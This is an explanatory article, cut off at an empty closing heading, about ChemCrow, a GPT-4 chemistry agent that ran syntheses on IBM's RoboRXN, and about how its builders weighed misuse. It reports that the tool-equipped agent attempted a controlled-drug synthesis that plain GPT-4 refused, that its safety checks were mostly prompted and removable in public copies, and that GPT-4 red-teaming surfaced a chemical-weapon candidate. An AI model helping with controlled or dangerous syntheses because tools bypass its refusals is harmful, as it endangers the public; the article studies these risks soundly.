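# ChemCrow, IBM RoboRXN and how the builders of LLM chemistry agents weighed misuse risk

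## How ChemCrow worked and what it made on IBM's robot

ChemCrow is a program that gives a large language model chemistry software to use. Six researchers from the Swiss university EPFL, the University of Rochester and IBM Research built it in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the language model: Andres M. Bran, Sam Cox, Oliver Schilter, Carlo Baldassari, Andrew White and Philippe Schwaller. They used ChemCrow to plan the syntheses of four known compounds and to have RoboRXN, IBM's remotely operated chemistry robot, make them. Their paper appeared in five preprint versions (v1 to v5) between April and October 2023, and in its final form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 8 May 2024. In EPFL's *An AI leap into chemical synthesis*, Schwaller says they named the program after crows because crows use tools well.

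Chemistry is a standard example of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds a molecule, plans a route to it and sends the order to a robot could in principle help someone make a medicine or a poison. ChemCrow's builders discussed misuse from the first preprint onwards. How seriously to take this risk depends partly on how the system worked, especially on how much it did without people.

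GPT-4 by itself did poorly at chemistry. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, report that it could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765, for example, or turn a compound's systematic name into a structure. Ordinary software does both exactly and at once. A language model writes by predicting the next fragment of text, and in chemistry a plausible fragment may describe a reaction that does not work.

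### The agent and its tools

The remedy was to make GPT-4 the core of an LLM agent, a program in which a large language model chooses actions, receives their results and repeats this until the task is done. ChemCrow's actions are calls to software tools, such as a database lookup or a reaction predictor. GPT-4 starts with the user's request and a list of the tools that gives each one's purpose and required input.

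From there the model writes in a fixed pattern. It describes the state of the task and what should come next under the heading "Thought", names a tool under "Action", and writes the tool's input under "Action Input". Text generation then pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and pastes the result under "Observation". GPT-4 reads the result and writes its next Thought. This cycle, called the ReAct loop, repeats until the model writes a final answer.

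In an early preprint of *ChemCrow*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) asked for a route to atorvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, and for the cost of the ingredients. GPT-4 first called a tool that converts names into SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). It passed the string to a synthesis planner, which returned a route from a close precursor of the drug. Then it looked up the prices one at a time, $9, $63 and $19, and gave a procedure and a total of $91. GPT-4 mainly contributed by choosing which tool to call next and passing the output of one tool to another.

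The tools fall into four groups:

| Kind of tool | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| General | Search the web and the scientific literature, run Python code, put a question to the user |
| Molecule | Convert names into SMILES or CAS numbers (unique registry numbers that identify substances), find prices and patents, compare two structures, suggest a small modification |
| Reaction | Classify a reaction, predict its product, plan a synthesis, send the plan to the robot |
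| Safety | Check a molecule against lists of dangerous chemicals, summarise its hazards |

The paper counts 18 tools, though its methods section describes 19 if the user who answers questions is included. Adding another takes little more than a plain-English description of what it does. The public version of the code included only 12. The three tools that predict reactions, plan syntheses and execute them all depend on one supplier, IBM.

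### RoboRXN

IBM's service, RXN for Chemistry, is an online system that predicts reactions and plans syntheses. IBM opened it free of charge in August 2018, and two years later, according to IBM Research's *RoboRXN*, its 15,000 users had generated more than 760,000 predictions. Schwaller, one of ChemCrow's two senior authors, had co-written the papers behind the service's main models.

RXN treats reaction prediction as a translation problem. Its model takes the SMILES of the starting materials and outputs the SMILES of the likely product. In October 2019 IBM added retrosynthesis, which works backward from a target molecule to its starting materials.

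Such a route leaves out most of the details a chemist needs to carry it out, including the order of addition, the amounts, the temperature and the stirring time. Chemists record those details in prose, so IBM's researchers labelled sentences from written procedures with the operations they describe and trained a model to convert whole procedures into structured lists of actions. They then used a large collection of these lists to train another model, which proposes the actions needed to carry out a given reaction. Software turns those actions into instructions for the robot.

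RoboRXN connected this software to an automated synthesis machine, creating a cloud lab, a laboratory that people operate remotely through software. IBM demonstrated it online to about twenty journalists on 26 August 2020. One of them picked the molecule, a candidate for treating Covid-19, and the machine made and analysed it in eight operations, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotics, AI, and Cloud Computing Combine to Supercharge Chemical and Drug Synthesis*. Chemistry World reported that this took under an hour. At the time, the system could handle at most five successive reactions, according to *IBM announces AI based chemistry lab* (2020). Wendy Warr, a cheminformatics consultant, told Chemistry World that people would probably still have to do a lot of the work of preparing materials and setting up the robot.

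Who could use the robot is less clear than the publicity suggested. IBM's Matteo Manica spoke of "bringing a chemical lab to your home", but IEEE Spectrum described narrower business plans, in which IBM would install the whole system at a company's site or license it for private clouds. Chemspeed's *IBM Expands AI-Driven Materials Discovery Capabilities, Signs New Industry Collaborations* (February 2022) put the number of RXN users above 29,000, but that figure counts people who used the prediction software, not those who ran the robot. Bran and colleagues, who built ChemCrow, had a special arrangement. In their last preprint they thank the RXN team for limited access "for the sole scope of executing the reported syntheses". Downloading the public code did not give anyone else that access.

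By 2026, IBM's public offering no longer included the robot. RXN for Chemistry's *An AI lab partner for chemical synthesis*, the service's page in January 2026, advertises free, individual and team plans and the conversion of recipes into machine-readable instructions for automated labs, but does not mention RoboRXN. The list of tools in the service's documentation does not include robot execution either, and programmatic access, which the ChemCrow paper described as free after registration, now requires a paid subscription. IBM may well still run the machine for its own research, but a customer in 2026 would apparently need to supply their own robot.

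### From a one-line request to DEET

The simplest of the four runs began with a request to plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent. The request named no compound, so the agent had to find one and chose DEET, a common repellent. It then needed DEET's SMILES, which the name-conversion tool supplies. Any request for a synthesis also automatically triggers the safety checks.

The execution tool then requested a synthesis plan and the corresponding sequence of robot actions from RXN. The platform validates these sequences and often rejects the first attempt, with errors such as "not enough solvent" or "invalid purify action". Normally a person would fix each error. In ChemCrow, GPT-4 reads the errors, edits the procedure (by increasing the amount of solvent, for example) and resubmits it until the platform accepts it.

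This repair loop is probably the most original part of the robot work. Bran and colleagues also say it eases concerns about lab safety, but that seems generous because the errors they quote concern whether the machine can run the steps as written. A procedure could pass every such check and still give the wrong product, or a dangerous one.

Once it has a valid sequence, the tool asks the user for permission to launch it. When the user agrees and the sequence starts, the tool returns a message that the launch succeeded. The tool's description includes no step that sends the chemical analysis back to GPT-4 so that it could judge the product and try again. The robot could support that kind of work. In *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes*, a planning program called Atinary SDLabs used RoboRXN to optimise one type of reaction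 on four starting materials, and reached conversions above 80% for all four.

The DEET was identified with two standard techniques. Liquid chromatography separates a mixture into its components, and mass spectrometry measures the masses of charged molecules. A DEET molecule that has picked up one proton should appear at 192, and the last preprint reports a measured value of 192.14.

The other three products were thiourea organocatalysts, small organic molecules that speed up certain reactions. Chemists had already published all three, which are known as Schreiner's, Ricci's and Takemoto's catalysts. Their masses also matched in the same test. (For Takemoto's catalyst, the printed value of 413.14 is the mass of the neutral molecule, but the label describes the protonated one, which should be one unit higher. This is probably a slip in the write-up.) The results support the claim that the robot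 made the intended compounds, because a matching mass is decent evidence when the ingredients are known and one product is much more likely than any other. However, mass cannot distinguish molecules that contain the same atoms in a different arrangement, and the procedures for the robot's four products give no yields or purities, so they don't show how well the robot made them.

### How autonomous the runs were

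Bran and colleagues write that ChemCrow "autonomously" ran the four syntheses. The word is fair for the part of the DEET run between the request and the launch, when no person had to pick the compound, work out the route or correct the robot's instructions. People did a good deal of work before and after that.

ChemCrow's users gave permission for experiments to launch, but the ChemCrow paper describes this step in two slightly different ways. Its description of the execution tool includes the request for permission as part of the tool. Its description of the tool for questions to the user says the user can instruct the agent to ask before it launches an experiment, which makes the step sound optional. Either way, the person who approves the launch is the person who asked for the compound. This guards against mistakes and runaway processes but would not stop a user with bad intentions. The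 obstacle for such a user was IBM's control over who could access the robot.

People, presumably at IBM, also prepared the chemicals and stocked the machine, much as Warr had predicted in 2020. The written procedures call for reagents already dissolved to a set concentration and, for Ricci's catalyst, a weighed solid in a glass ampoule that breaks when the reactor is pressurized. According to the article, human operators and expert chemists heavily review and control any automated chemical platform.

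The chemistry was also easy. Each of the four products is made by joining two ready-made building blocks in a single reaction, and the platform could already run five reactions in a row in 2020. Bran and colleagues concede that anyone with access to the same tools could have used them one by one, "with likely the same result". The runs did show that a language model could turn an English sentence into a working robot program, but not that it could do chemistry unaided.

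A user directed ChemCrow step by step in the work on the new chromophore (a molecule that absorbs light at particular wavelengths), unlike in the work on the other four molecules. This difference tends to be lost in summaries of the paper. ChemCrow loaded and cleaned a public dataset of 20,247 combinations of chromophores and solvents, then trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the wavelength at which a molecule absorbs most strongly. The team had 35 candidate molecules that appeared in no patent or major database and seemed possible to make from chemicals in the robot's stock. The user asked for absorption at 369 nanometres, and ChemCrow suggested one of the 35.

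As far as the written record shows, the robot did not make the chromophore. The procedure in the last preprint describes ordinary bench work, with round-bottom flasks, extractions and column purification, whereas the four robot procedures all begin with the same type of steel reactor. Bran and colleagues word the abstract carefully, writing that ChemCrow executed the four syntheses but guided the discovery of the chromophore.

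The new molecule absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, 33 short of the target. Bran and colleagues call this approximately the desired property. The random forest's typical error was 37 nanometres, so a miss of about this size was to be expected. A single molecule shows little more than that the suggestion was sensible.

### How good the answers were

The team also compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks, such as planning the synthesis of a drug, proposing a new catalyst and explaining a reaction mechanism. Four expert chemists graded the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion. Nearly all the tasks measured competence, unlike red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour from a system.

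To hide which system had written each answer, the team shuffled the answers and had ChemCrow's output rewritten in the style of an ordinary assistant. This blinding was sensible but imperfect. The team also drew the molecules in each answer. Because GPT-4's names and descriptions often disagreed, the chemists were partly grading the team's interpretation of what GPT-4 had meant.

The chemists rated ChemCrow higher than GPT-4 on correctness and completion. The two scored about the same on reasoning, as expected, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. The journal article shows the averages in a chart but doesn't state them in the text. The early preprint gives numbers from a smaller test with 12 use cases and 13 tools. On a ten-point scale, human graders gave ChemCrow 9.25 for factual accuracy against 4.79 for GPT-4, and 9.62 against 6.87 for completing the task. The gaps are large, but the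 authors helped design the tasks around the kind of tools they had built, and they acknowledge a possible bias in the selection.

GPT-4 alone did beat ChemCrow on some of the easy tasks, where it could reproduce a well-known synthesis from its training data. One of these was DEET, which became ChemCrow's best-known product, but the chemists preferred GPT-4's written answer. For DEET, the tools were useful because they gave ChemCrow access to the robot. They improved the chemistry mainly on less familiar molecules.

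The team also had GPT-4 grade both systems' answers as a teacher would mark two students, and it got the comparison backwards. For Takemoto's catalyst, GPT-4 had proposed a long route with needless steps that did not lead to the product, while ChemCrow had proposed the single reaction that later worked on the robot. The grader gave GPT-4's answer the higher mark and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis". Bran and colleagues conclude that a model without the knowledge to solve a problem also lacks the knowledge to mark it, and judges the answer by its fluency instead. Non-experts, for whom ChemCrow was supposed to make chemistry easier, might well make the same mistake.

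ChemCrow's results were only partly repeatable. The team ran one task five times, asking it to predict the products of a reaction with two different catalysts and then explain the difference. The prediction tool returned the correct products every time, but in two of the five runs GPT-4 misread the SMILES of one product, mistook it for a different class of compound and gave a wrong explanation as a result.

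These results date from 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed the one used. Current LLM agents can optimise reaction conditions and direct laboratory robots. *RoboChemist* (2025) describes a robot that handles glassware itself, pouring, stirring and heating in experiments of up to five manual steps. Even so, *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) argues that such machines should be partners to human chemists, not replacements.

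## The safety checks and what they could stop

Three of ChemCrow's tools dealt only with safety. ControlledChemicalCheck and ExplosiveCheck look up a molecule and can end the task, while SafetySummary writes advice for whoever is going to handle it. In the journal article, Bran and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Tool | Input | Source consulted | Output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
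| ControlledChemicalCheck | CAS number or SMILES | Schedules 1 to 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention; the Australia Group's list of precursors | Whether the molecule is on a list or, failing that, whether it resembles one that is | A match stops the run; a resemblance produces a warning |
| ExplosiveCheck | Name or CAS number | GHS ratings in PubChem, a public chemical database | Whether the rating is "Explosive" | A warning or an error |
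| SafetySummary | Any molecule | PubChem, then GPT-4 where PubChem has no data | Operator hazards, GHS information, environmental risk and societal impact | Advice in the final answer |

The tools address both accidents, in which a chemist is hurt by following a bad procedure, and deliberate attempts to hurt people. Of the three, only the control-list check has much bearing on deliberate misuse, but Bran and colleagues write that they created even this one "to reduce unintended risks".

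### What the lists and ratings are for

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states, according to the Stimson Center's *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare* (2021). Its three Schedules list the chemicals that governments must declare and open to verification. Each Schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, the ingredients used to make them. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no use except as weapons, but industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk for ordinary products. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, keeps a separate list of precursors that exporters generally need a licence to ship.

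Most of these chemicals are restricted rather than banned outright. Many are dual use, and a match normally leads to a declaration, a licence application or an inspection. ChemCrow instead stops when it finds a match, which is a cautious choice for a research prototype, though it will sometimes turn away a chemist with a good reason to ask.

The lists also cover fewer chemicals than the treaty, whose definition of a chemical weapon includes any chemical, listed or not, that someone turns into a weapon through its toxic effects. The Schedules exist to support verification and declarations, and Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedules* warns against reading them as a complete catalogue of chemical weapons.

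GHS, by contrast, gives manufacturers, shippers and laboratories a common set of hazard classes and warning labels. An "Explosive" rating helps people handle a compound safely but doesn't show why they want it. Nitroglycerin, for instance, is both an explosive and an old heart medicine.

SafetySummary puts this kind of information into readable form. When PubChem lacks data, GPT-4 may fill the gap from its own knowledge but must say so. This disclosure helps a trained chemist, who can check the doubtful part, but it probably helps a beginner much less. Fluent guesses are risky in a hazard summary, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn in *LabSafety Bench* that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to overestimate how reliable language models are in the laboratory.

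### When the checks ran

Bran and colleagues write in the journal article that the two lookup tools run automatically on requests for a synthesis. But in a figure caption in the supplement, they write that the agent follows the safety workflow every time it receives a prompt.

The ChemCrow paper illustrates the workflow with two cases. In the first, a user asks how to make the painkiller paracetamol and requests safety information. Paracetamol is not on the control lists, so ChemCrow continues and adds general laboratory advice to the procedure. In the second, the molecule is a controlled chemical, so ChemCrow stops and warns that proposing compounds with similar properties is illegal and unethical. In a further task involving nitroglycerin, ChemCrow found that the compound was explosive and stopped before planning a synthesis, so the graders had no answer to score.

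The team published its experiments as notebooks in ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs*, an online repository of White's laboratory at Rochester. The notebooks show in more detail how the runs were stopped. In the nitroglycerin run, GPT-4 wrote that it needed to check whether the compound was an explosive or a chemical weapon. It called ExplosiveCheck with a SMILES string, and the tool returned a request for a CAS number. GPT-4 looked up the number and called the tool again, which returned the result that the molecule was explosive. GPT-4 then declined to give a plan. The controlled-chemical run followed the same steps, including the request for a CAS number.

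In both runs, the check ran because GPT-4 called it, and GPT-4 wrote the refusal. A hard-coded safeguard is part of the program and runs whatever the language model writes, but a prompted one depends on the model following an instruction, which it usually does. The journal article describes ChemCrow's safeguards as a combination of the two, but the refusals in these logs look prompted.

The logs from the robot runs are also weak evidence that hard-coded checks screened requests before they reached the robot. In the DEET run, GPT-4 called ExplosiveCheck before the launch but after the planner had returned a full procedure, so the check could have prevented the experiment but not the disclosure of the procedure. That log shows no comparison with the control lists. In the log for Takemoto's catalyst, GPT-4 goes from converting the name to executing the synthesis with no safety check in between.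 The automatic checks may have run without leaving a trace, or the team may have added them after these runs. Nothing went wrong, since both compounds are ordinary.

It is also hard to tell how much the control-list check contributed to the one misuse case. The team gave the same request to GPT-4 without any tools, and GPT-4 refused that too, on the grounds that supplying such information would be unethical. The request named a known chemical weapon outright, which makes it about the easiest possible case for both the list and the model. (When GPT-4 then graded the two refusals, it gave ChemCrow 8 and plain GPT-4 7, and marked both down for failing to propose a compound. As a measure of safety, these grades are worthless.)

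The safety check correctly stopped both of two plainly worded requests, which shows that it can work. Two requests are too few to estimate how often it would fail, and the journal article reports no red-teaming that would help estimate this.

### The limits of the checks, and what stood behind them

A check against a control list can catch only the chemicals on that list. In the last preprint, Bran and colleagues describe a tool that only compares CAS numbers. The tool in the journal version also accepts a structure and, if it finds no match, measures how closely the molecule resembles each listed one. This is an improvement, but a close resemblance triggers a warning rather than stopping the work. Resemblance is also a rough guide to what a molecule does in the body, because a small structural change can greatly alter its effects. People working on harmless molecules will therefore sometimes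 get the same warning.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse some dangerous requests, which partly makes up for this limit. The model can respond to a purpose that the user states, which a list cannot do. But users need not state a purpose, and the model's judgement varies with wording and context, unlike a database lookup. It makes sense to have both safeguards because they fail in different ways.

Hazard ratings also have gaps. For compounds without an explosive rating, ExplosiveCheck returns "not known to be explosive", whether experts have tested the compound and found it stable or nobody has ever rated it. New molecules, which many chemists want from such a system, are the least likely to have a rating. SafetySummary offers some help, but GPT-4's answers may be guesses.

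The three tools look up molecules but do not examine reactions. Much of the danger in a laboratory comes from how molecules interact, such as when a mixture overheats or produces an unexpected by-product. According to the journal article, execution stops if ChemCrow deems the proposed reaction dangerous, but the tools as described could not establish whether a reaction is dangerous.

For reactions and unrated compounds, the main safeguard was a competent person. Bran and colleagues mention expert review only in a sentence about automated platforms in general, and they do not describe who reviewed the ChemCrow runs, what the reviewers looked for or whether they rejected any. The Takemoto log shows one physical constraint. The robot did not recognise one of the ingredients, so the run paused until the user told the agent how to enter it. Someone with access to the machine still had to supply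 the chemical, and a chemist who loads the ingredients for a reaction is well placed to notice what they will make.

IBM's control over access was probably the strongest barrier to misuse of the robot. Even ChemCrow's builders had only limited access, with no automatic right to order a fifth compound. This barrier does not depend on GPT-4 refusing harmful requests or on a database being complete. It also holds if someone rewrites the agent, because IBM decides who can use the machine. It does not stop a user who only wants a written procedure. Stopping that user depends on the checks inside the agent and GPT-4's refusals.

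### What the public could download

In the notes to an early release of the ChemCrow package, the developers said they had left tools out of the public version "because of API usage restrictions and dual-use concern". (An API is the interface through which one program calls another, in this case mostly commercial services that require a key.) On the page for the later ChemCrow package, they gave only the first reason. They did not explain the change there, so they may have stopped worrying about dual use or simply tidied up the text.

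The README, the introductory page of the code repository, doesn't list the 12 public tools or mention the safety checks, RoboRXN or any other robot. IBM's online service for reaction prediction and synthesis planning can be slow and requires a key, so Bran and colleagues provide versions that users can run on their own computers.

The local versions are convenient for chemists, but IBM cannot enforce limits on software that runs on someone else's machine as it can on its own service, where it can close a user's account. The team likewise cannot enforce the use of its safety tools in other people's copies of the code. It released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it, and by April 2025 users had made 107 forks, or copies that they could develop separately. Most of these people presumably wanted to learn from the code or adapt it for research. But the checks work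 only if users keep them, so they protect against accidents better than against a determined user.

Only the safeguards that other people control are sure to remain if someone changes the code. OpenAI applies its training and usage rules to every program that calls its models, chemical suppliers decide whom to sell to, governments license exports of listed precursors, and robot operators can refuse a job. Publishing the code did not directly weaken any of these safeguards, but it made preventing misuse depend more on them.

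### An outside benchmark

In December 2023, between ChemCrow's last preprint and the journal article, a group from the University of Science and Technology of China, Microsoft Research and Nanyang Technological University proposed a more systematic approach. *Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science* (He, Feng et al., 2023) introduced SciGuard, a system meant to control misuse of scientific AI models, and SciMT-Safety, a set of red-teaming requests for comparing the safety of different systems. The group tested for harmful responses and also ran benign requests to check whether a system was safe only because it was unhelpful. They report that SciGuard had the least harmful impact of the systems they assessed, with no loss of performance on the benign requests.

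This test is much better than two hand-picked cases because it measures both kinds of error. The result still calls for some caution, since the same team designed the safeguard and the test. It also doesn't apply to ChemCrow's three tools, which are different safeguards.

He et al. sort the risks of scientific AI into nine kinds, including harmful new substances, harmful new uses for existing ones, inaccurate results, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. ChemCrow's control-list check addresses part of the first. They also argue that harm in science depends heavily on context. A substance that is toxic to people may be valuable for pest control or pain relief, and one that is harmless to people may damage an ecosystem. If they are right, a safeguard has to consider the request as well as the molecule, so a lookup tool can only be one part of it.

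OSU NLP Group nonetheless used the lookup design in *Safety Check*, part of a later open toolkit for chemistry agents. Like ChemCrow, it has a language model write up hazard information, and its sample report on ethanol includes an entry on "Societal Impact", one of the headings in ChemCrow's summary.

### Better ways to check a list

People who enforce export controls ran into the weaknesses of list matching long before anyone built chemistry agents. A customs officer has to decide quickly whether a declared chemical is on any of several overlapping lists. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) explains why matching names or numbers is not enough. One chemical can have many names, and closely related forms of it have different CAS numbers. Some entries in the Schedules also define a family of chemicals by a shared core to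 which various groups can attach. A family can have a practically unlimited number of members, including some nobody has yet made, so no list of CAS numbers can cover it.

A safety check can identify controlled chemicals by comparing structures. The Stimson Center's prototype stored the structures and family definitions from eight control lists, converted whatever the user entered into a structure and looked for a match. Tests in 2022 showed that it could work quickly under the right circumstances but was not ready for use at a border post. It ran only on desktop software, and it converted names and numbers so unreliably that testers had to consult outside databases.

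Stefano Costanzi, the American University chemist whose group developed the prototype, has since built CMF-CW (Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists), which anyone can use for free in a web browser. According to American University, it converts a chemical's name or other identifier into a structure and checks that structure against listed chemicals and families of chemicals. It covers the two sets of lists that ChemCrow used, plus the chemical weapons section of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement for arms and dual-use goods.

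The journal version of ChemCrow's check deals with the same problem less precisely. It uses a similarity score, which measures general likeness, so someone has to choose how much likeness should trigger a warning, whereas the treaty's family definitions give a yes-or-no answer. Adding a tool to ChemCrow takes little work, so a structure-based screen using those definitions would be an obvious upgrade for an agent like it. The screen would still cover only listed chemicals and families, and someone would still need to interpret a match. A customs officer can hold a shipment and ask the exporter what the chemical is for, but ChemCrow's check could only stop the request, give a warning or let it through.

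## What the authors said about misuse, from first preprint to journal

Bran and colleagues gave their sternest warning about misuse in the first preprint, on 11 April 2023. Over the following year they softened it, then almost entirely stopped discussing deliberate misuse. Another group's published warning about drug-discovery software and White's own work testing GPT-4 for OpenAI probably shaped the first preprint.

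### Before the first preprint

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the journal that later published the ChemCrow article. For a conference on malicious uses of chemistry and biology, they had adapted a model they normally used to find medicines so that it looked for toxic molecules. Campbell, Herington and White recount in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2023) that the model generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than a known weapon.

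Nobody made the new molecules, so their toxicity remains a prediction. The experiment showed that designing such molecules takes little effort for people who already have a good model, but it did not test whether anyone could make them.

White began testing early versions of GPT-4 in September 2022, as one of about 50 outside experts on OpenAI's red team. Murgia (2023) reports in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the work. White told the newspaper that GPT-4, when connected to outside sources of information, had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He expected the model to help everyone do chemistry "faster and more accurately", but also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry. Right now, that exists."

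The article appeared three days after the first ChemCrow preprint. In the preprint's abstract, Bran and colleagues warn of "a significant risk of misuse". According to Murgia, OpenAI used the testers' findings to keep such results out of the public release. The testers she interviewed were still worried about plug-ins, which connect a language model to outside services. ChemCrow is essentially GPT-4 with a set of chemistry plug-ins, so White was helping to build the kind of system that worried his fellow testers.

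White was also enthusiastic about connecting language models to chemistry tools. In a commentary that the University of Rochester publicised in May 2023, he predicted that the models were "about to be stapled to every tool in chemistry" and compared them to the creation of the internet. This enthusiasm is compatible with concern about misuse, because if the benefit comes from connecting the model to tools, much of the danger does too.

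### How the text changed

| Version | Date | IBM authors and robot syntheses | Treatment of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 11 April 2023 | No | "A significant risk of misuse" |
| v2 | 12 April 2023 | No | Warning kept; a drug synthesis redacted |
| v3 | 16 June 2023 | Yes | Model safeguards still "become fragile" once tools are added |
| v4 | 21 June 2023 | No | Safety protocols "resilient against circumvention" |
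| v5 | 2 October 2023 | Yes | Dual-use paragraph and the abstract's warning gone; "unintended risks" kept |
| Journal | 8 May 2024 | Yes | "Unintended risks" only; extensive mitigation "not currently essential" |

The program grew over the same period, from 13 tools in v1 to 18 in v5.

In v1, Bran and colleagues argue that developers have trained language models to refuse dangerous requests, but that this training holds up poorly once a model has tools. One of their test tasks gave the argument some support. Plain GPT-4 declined to explain how to make a controlled drug and offered general safety advice, whereas ChemCrow attempted the task. GPT-4, acting as the grader, gave ChemCrow 9 out of 10 and the refusal 5. Bran and colleagues present this as an example of how tools "can open doors to unintended use". The case shows that the concern was more than theoretical, though not how often the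 problem occurs. The early versions also included a demonstration of misuse, which the authors later removed.

The oddest change came in June, when the authors went from calling safeguards fragile in v3 to calling them resilient in v4 within five days. The two statements may both be true, since v3 refers to the refusals that OpenAI trained into GPT-4 and v4 to ChemCrow's own protocols. Still, v4 is much more reassuring than v3, and five days is very little time to establish that a safeguard resists determined users. The risk sections of v5 and the journal article do not repeat the claim of resilience, and neither version reports a test that would support it.

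The October revision deleted a paragraph and also changed the wording about risk elsewhere. In v1, the section on risks opens by stating that programs like ChemCrow "present potential risks that must be acknowledged and addressed". Nearly the same sentence opens the section in v5, but it now states that such programs "empower non-expert researchers". The authors had earlier called for guidance on ethics as well as intellectual property, and for help from "legal and ethical experts", but the v5 passage mentions only intellectual property and legal experts. In the conclusion to v1, the authors write that ChemCrow's abilities extend to "synthesis planning of potentially hazardous substances". By the journal version, the same sentence refers to substances "across a wide range of molecular complexity".

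Each of these edits could be ordinary polishing, but together they shift the discussion from deliberate misuse of ChemCrow to what might go wrong by accident. The remaining text covers untrained users hurting themselves, wrong answers and ownership of the results.

In v1 of the preprint, Bran and colleagues wrote that it was "essential to implement additional measures" against potential threats. In the journal article, they write that ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of using the individual open-source tools, so "extensive mitigation strategies are not currently essential". They add that developers should consider such measures if new tools bring notable new risks.

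For the ChemCrow of 2023 this is a reasonable argument, since an expert could have used the same tools one by one. But it fits badly with the abstract of the same article, in which the authors say that ChemCrow "lowers barriers for non-experts". A program that lets non-experts do what used to take training changes who can use the tools, even if every tool was already available. The authors cannot fully claim the wider access as a benefit and leave it out of the risk. (Some of the tools, including IBM's robot, were not open source either.)

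The journal article no longer makes the argument about deliberate misuse, but readers can find it in three papers the article still cites: Urbina's 2022 paper, a follow-up by the same group, and White's paper on censoring data. The article cites all three to support a single sentence about the importance of responsible development.

### Possible reasons for the change

The authors do not explain in the journal article why they made the cuts. The supplementary files listed with the article include no peer-review file, which might have shown whether referees or editors asked for the cuts.

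The timing gives only limited support to the obvious explanation, which is that IBM may not have wanted its robot in a paper about chemical weapons. The IBM authors, the robot and the warning all appear together in v3 and in the abstract that Bran and colleagues submitted to a Swiss chemistry conference in 2023. The removal of IBM and the robot five days after v3 suggests that someone objected, but the reason could just as well have been that IBM had not yet cleared its results for publication.

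The program had also changed. In v1 the authors say only that safety checks and expert review "could be considered for integration". By v5 they describe checks that ChemCrow already runs. A team that has added safeguards has some reason to sound less alarmed, but these checks don't justify dropping the subject, because checking against a list of known chemicals offers little protection against new ones.

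They may also have decided that describing misuse was itself a risk. That would explain why they removed the demonstration, but not why they removed the general warning, which gave no one any practical help.

### Censoring data instead of requests

In the same month as v1, White and two Rochester colleagues, Quintina Campbell and Jonathan Herington, proposed a different safeguard. They were concerned with people who train their own models on public data, for instance to predict toxicity. Campbell and colleagues described misuse as a chain of steps, from planning through design and manufacture to use, each a barrier that takes skill or resources to pass. Their proposal was meant to make the design step harder for individuals and small groups, but they did not expect it to stop states, which can collect their own data.

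Campbell and colleagues are sceptical of safeguards that screen a user's requests or a model's answers. They write that such filters may stop people with very little expertise but probably not people with moderate skills, and that users can switch them off in software that runs on their own computers. ChemCrow's safety tools are filters of this kind. They also cite the ChemCrow preprint as one of several examples of GPT-4 helping with dangerous compounds. In April 2023, one of ChemCrow's two senior authors was therefore arguing in print that the kind of protection ChemCrow came to rely on was weak.

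Their alternative was to publish datasets with deliberate errors in the sensitive part. The aim is to make a model's error much larger for sensitive molecules than for the rest. Error is usually measured as the average of (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the value the model predicts for a molecule and y is the measured value. The expected error is the square of the bias, which is how far the predictions are off on average, plus the variance, which is how much they change when the model learns from a different sample.

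A data owner can add noise to the measured values or to the descriptions of the molecules. In theory, noise in the values makes predictions scatter but leaves them right on average. Noise in the descriptions also pulls the predictions away from the extremes, which is useful when the most extreme values are the most dangerous.

Campbell and colleagues tried this on three problems of increasing difficulty:

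- They fitted a cubic curve to 25 points at a time, 100 times over. Noise in the values increased the variance, and noise in the inputs increased both variance and bias, as the theory predicts.
- They trained a small neural network on 500 artificial data points with 50 inputs each. Noise in the inputs produced a larger error in the sensitive region than leaving out the sensitive data altogether.
- They trained a network that reads molecular structures to predict lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for an oily liquid over water. This harmless property stood in for a dangerous one, with values above a threshold counting as sensitive. They swapped the sensitive molecules for others that resembled them, closely for low noise (a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is the maximum) and only distantly for high noise (0.1 to 0.2). They repeated the test with four thresholds.

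The last test is the closest to real use, and its result is the least favourable to the new method. Adding noise to the measured values had little useful effect. Adding noise to the structures worked, but so did omitting the sensitive molecules, which Campbell and colleagues call an effective baseline. Noise has the advantage that the data owner can adjust how much damage it does, but that is a modest gain over omission, which takes no effort. The team had begun by arguing that omission was inadequate because models can extrapolate beyond their data.

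Either method can also harm useful models. In the curve-fitting test, omission made predictions less stable in the harmless region as well. A more basic problem is that drug developers need accurate toxicity data to reject toxic candidates, so a model that cannot recognise poisons is less useful both to them and to poisoners. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, but they did not test the method on toxicity data, so how much usefulness would be lost remains unknown. The method would also do little to prevent misuse of an agent like ChemCrow, which mostly looks up known facts and calls models that others have already trained.

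### Coscientist's misuse test

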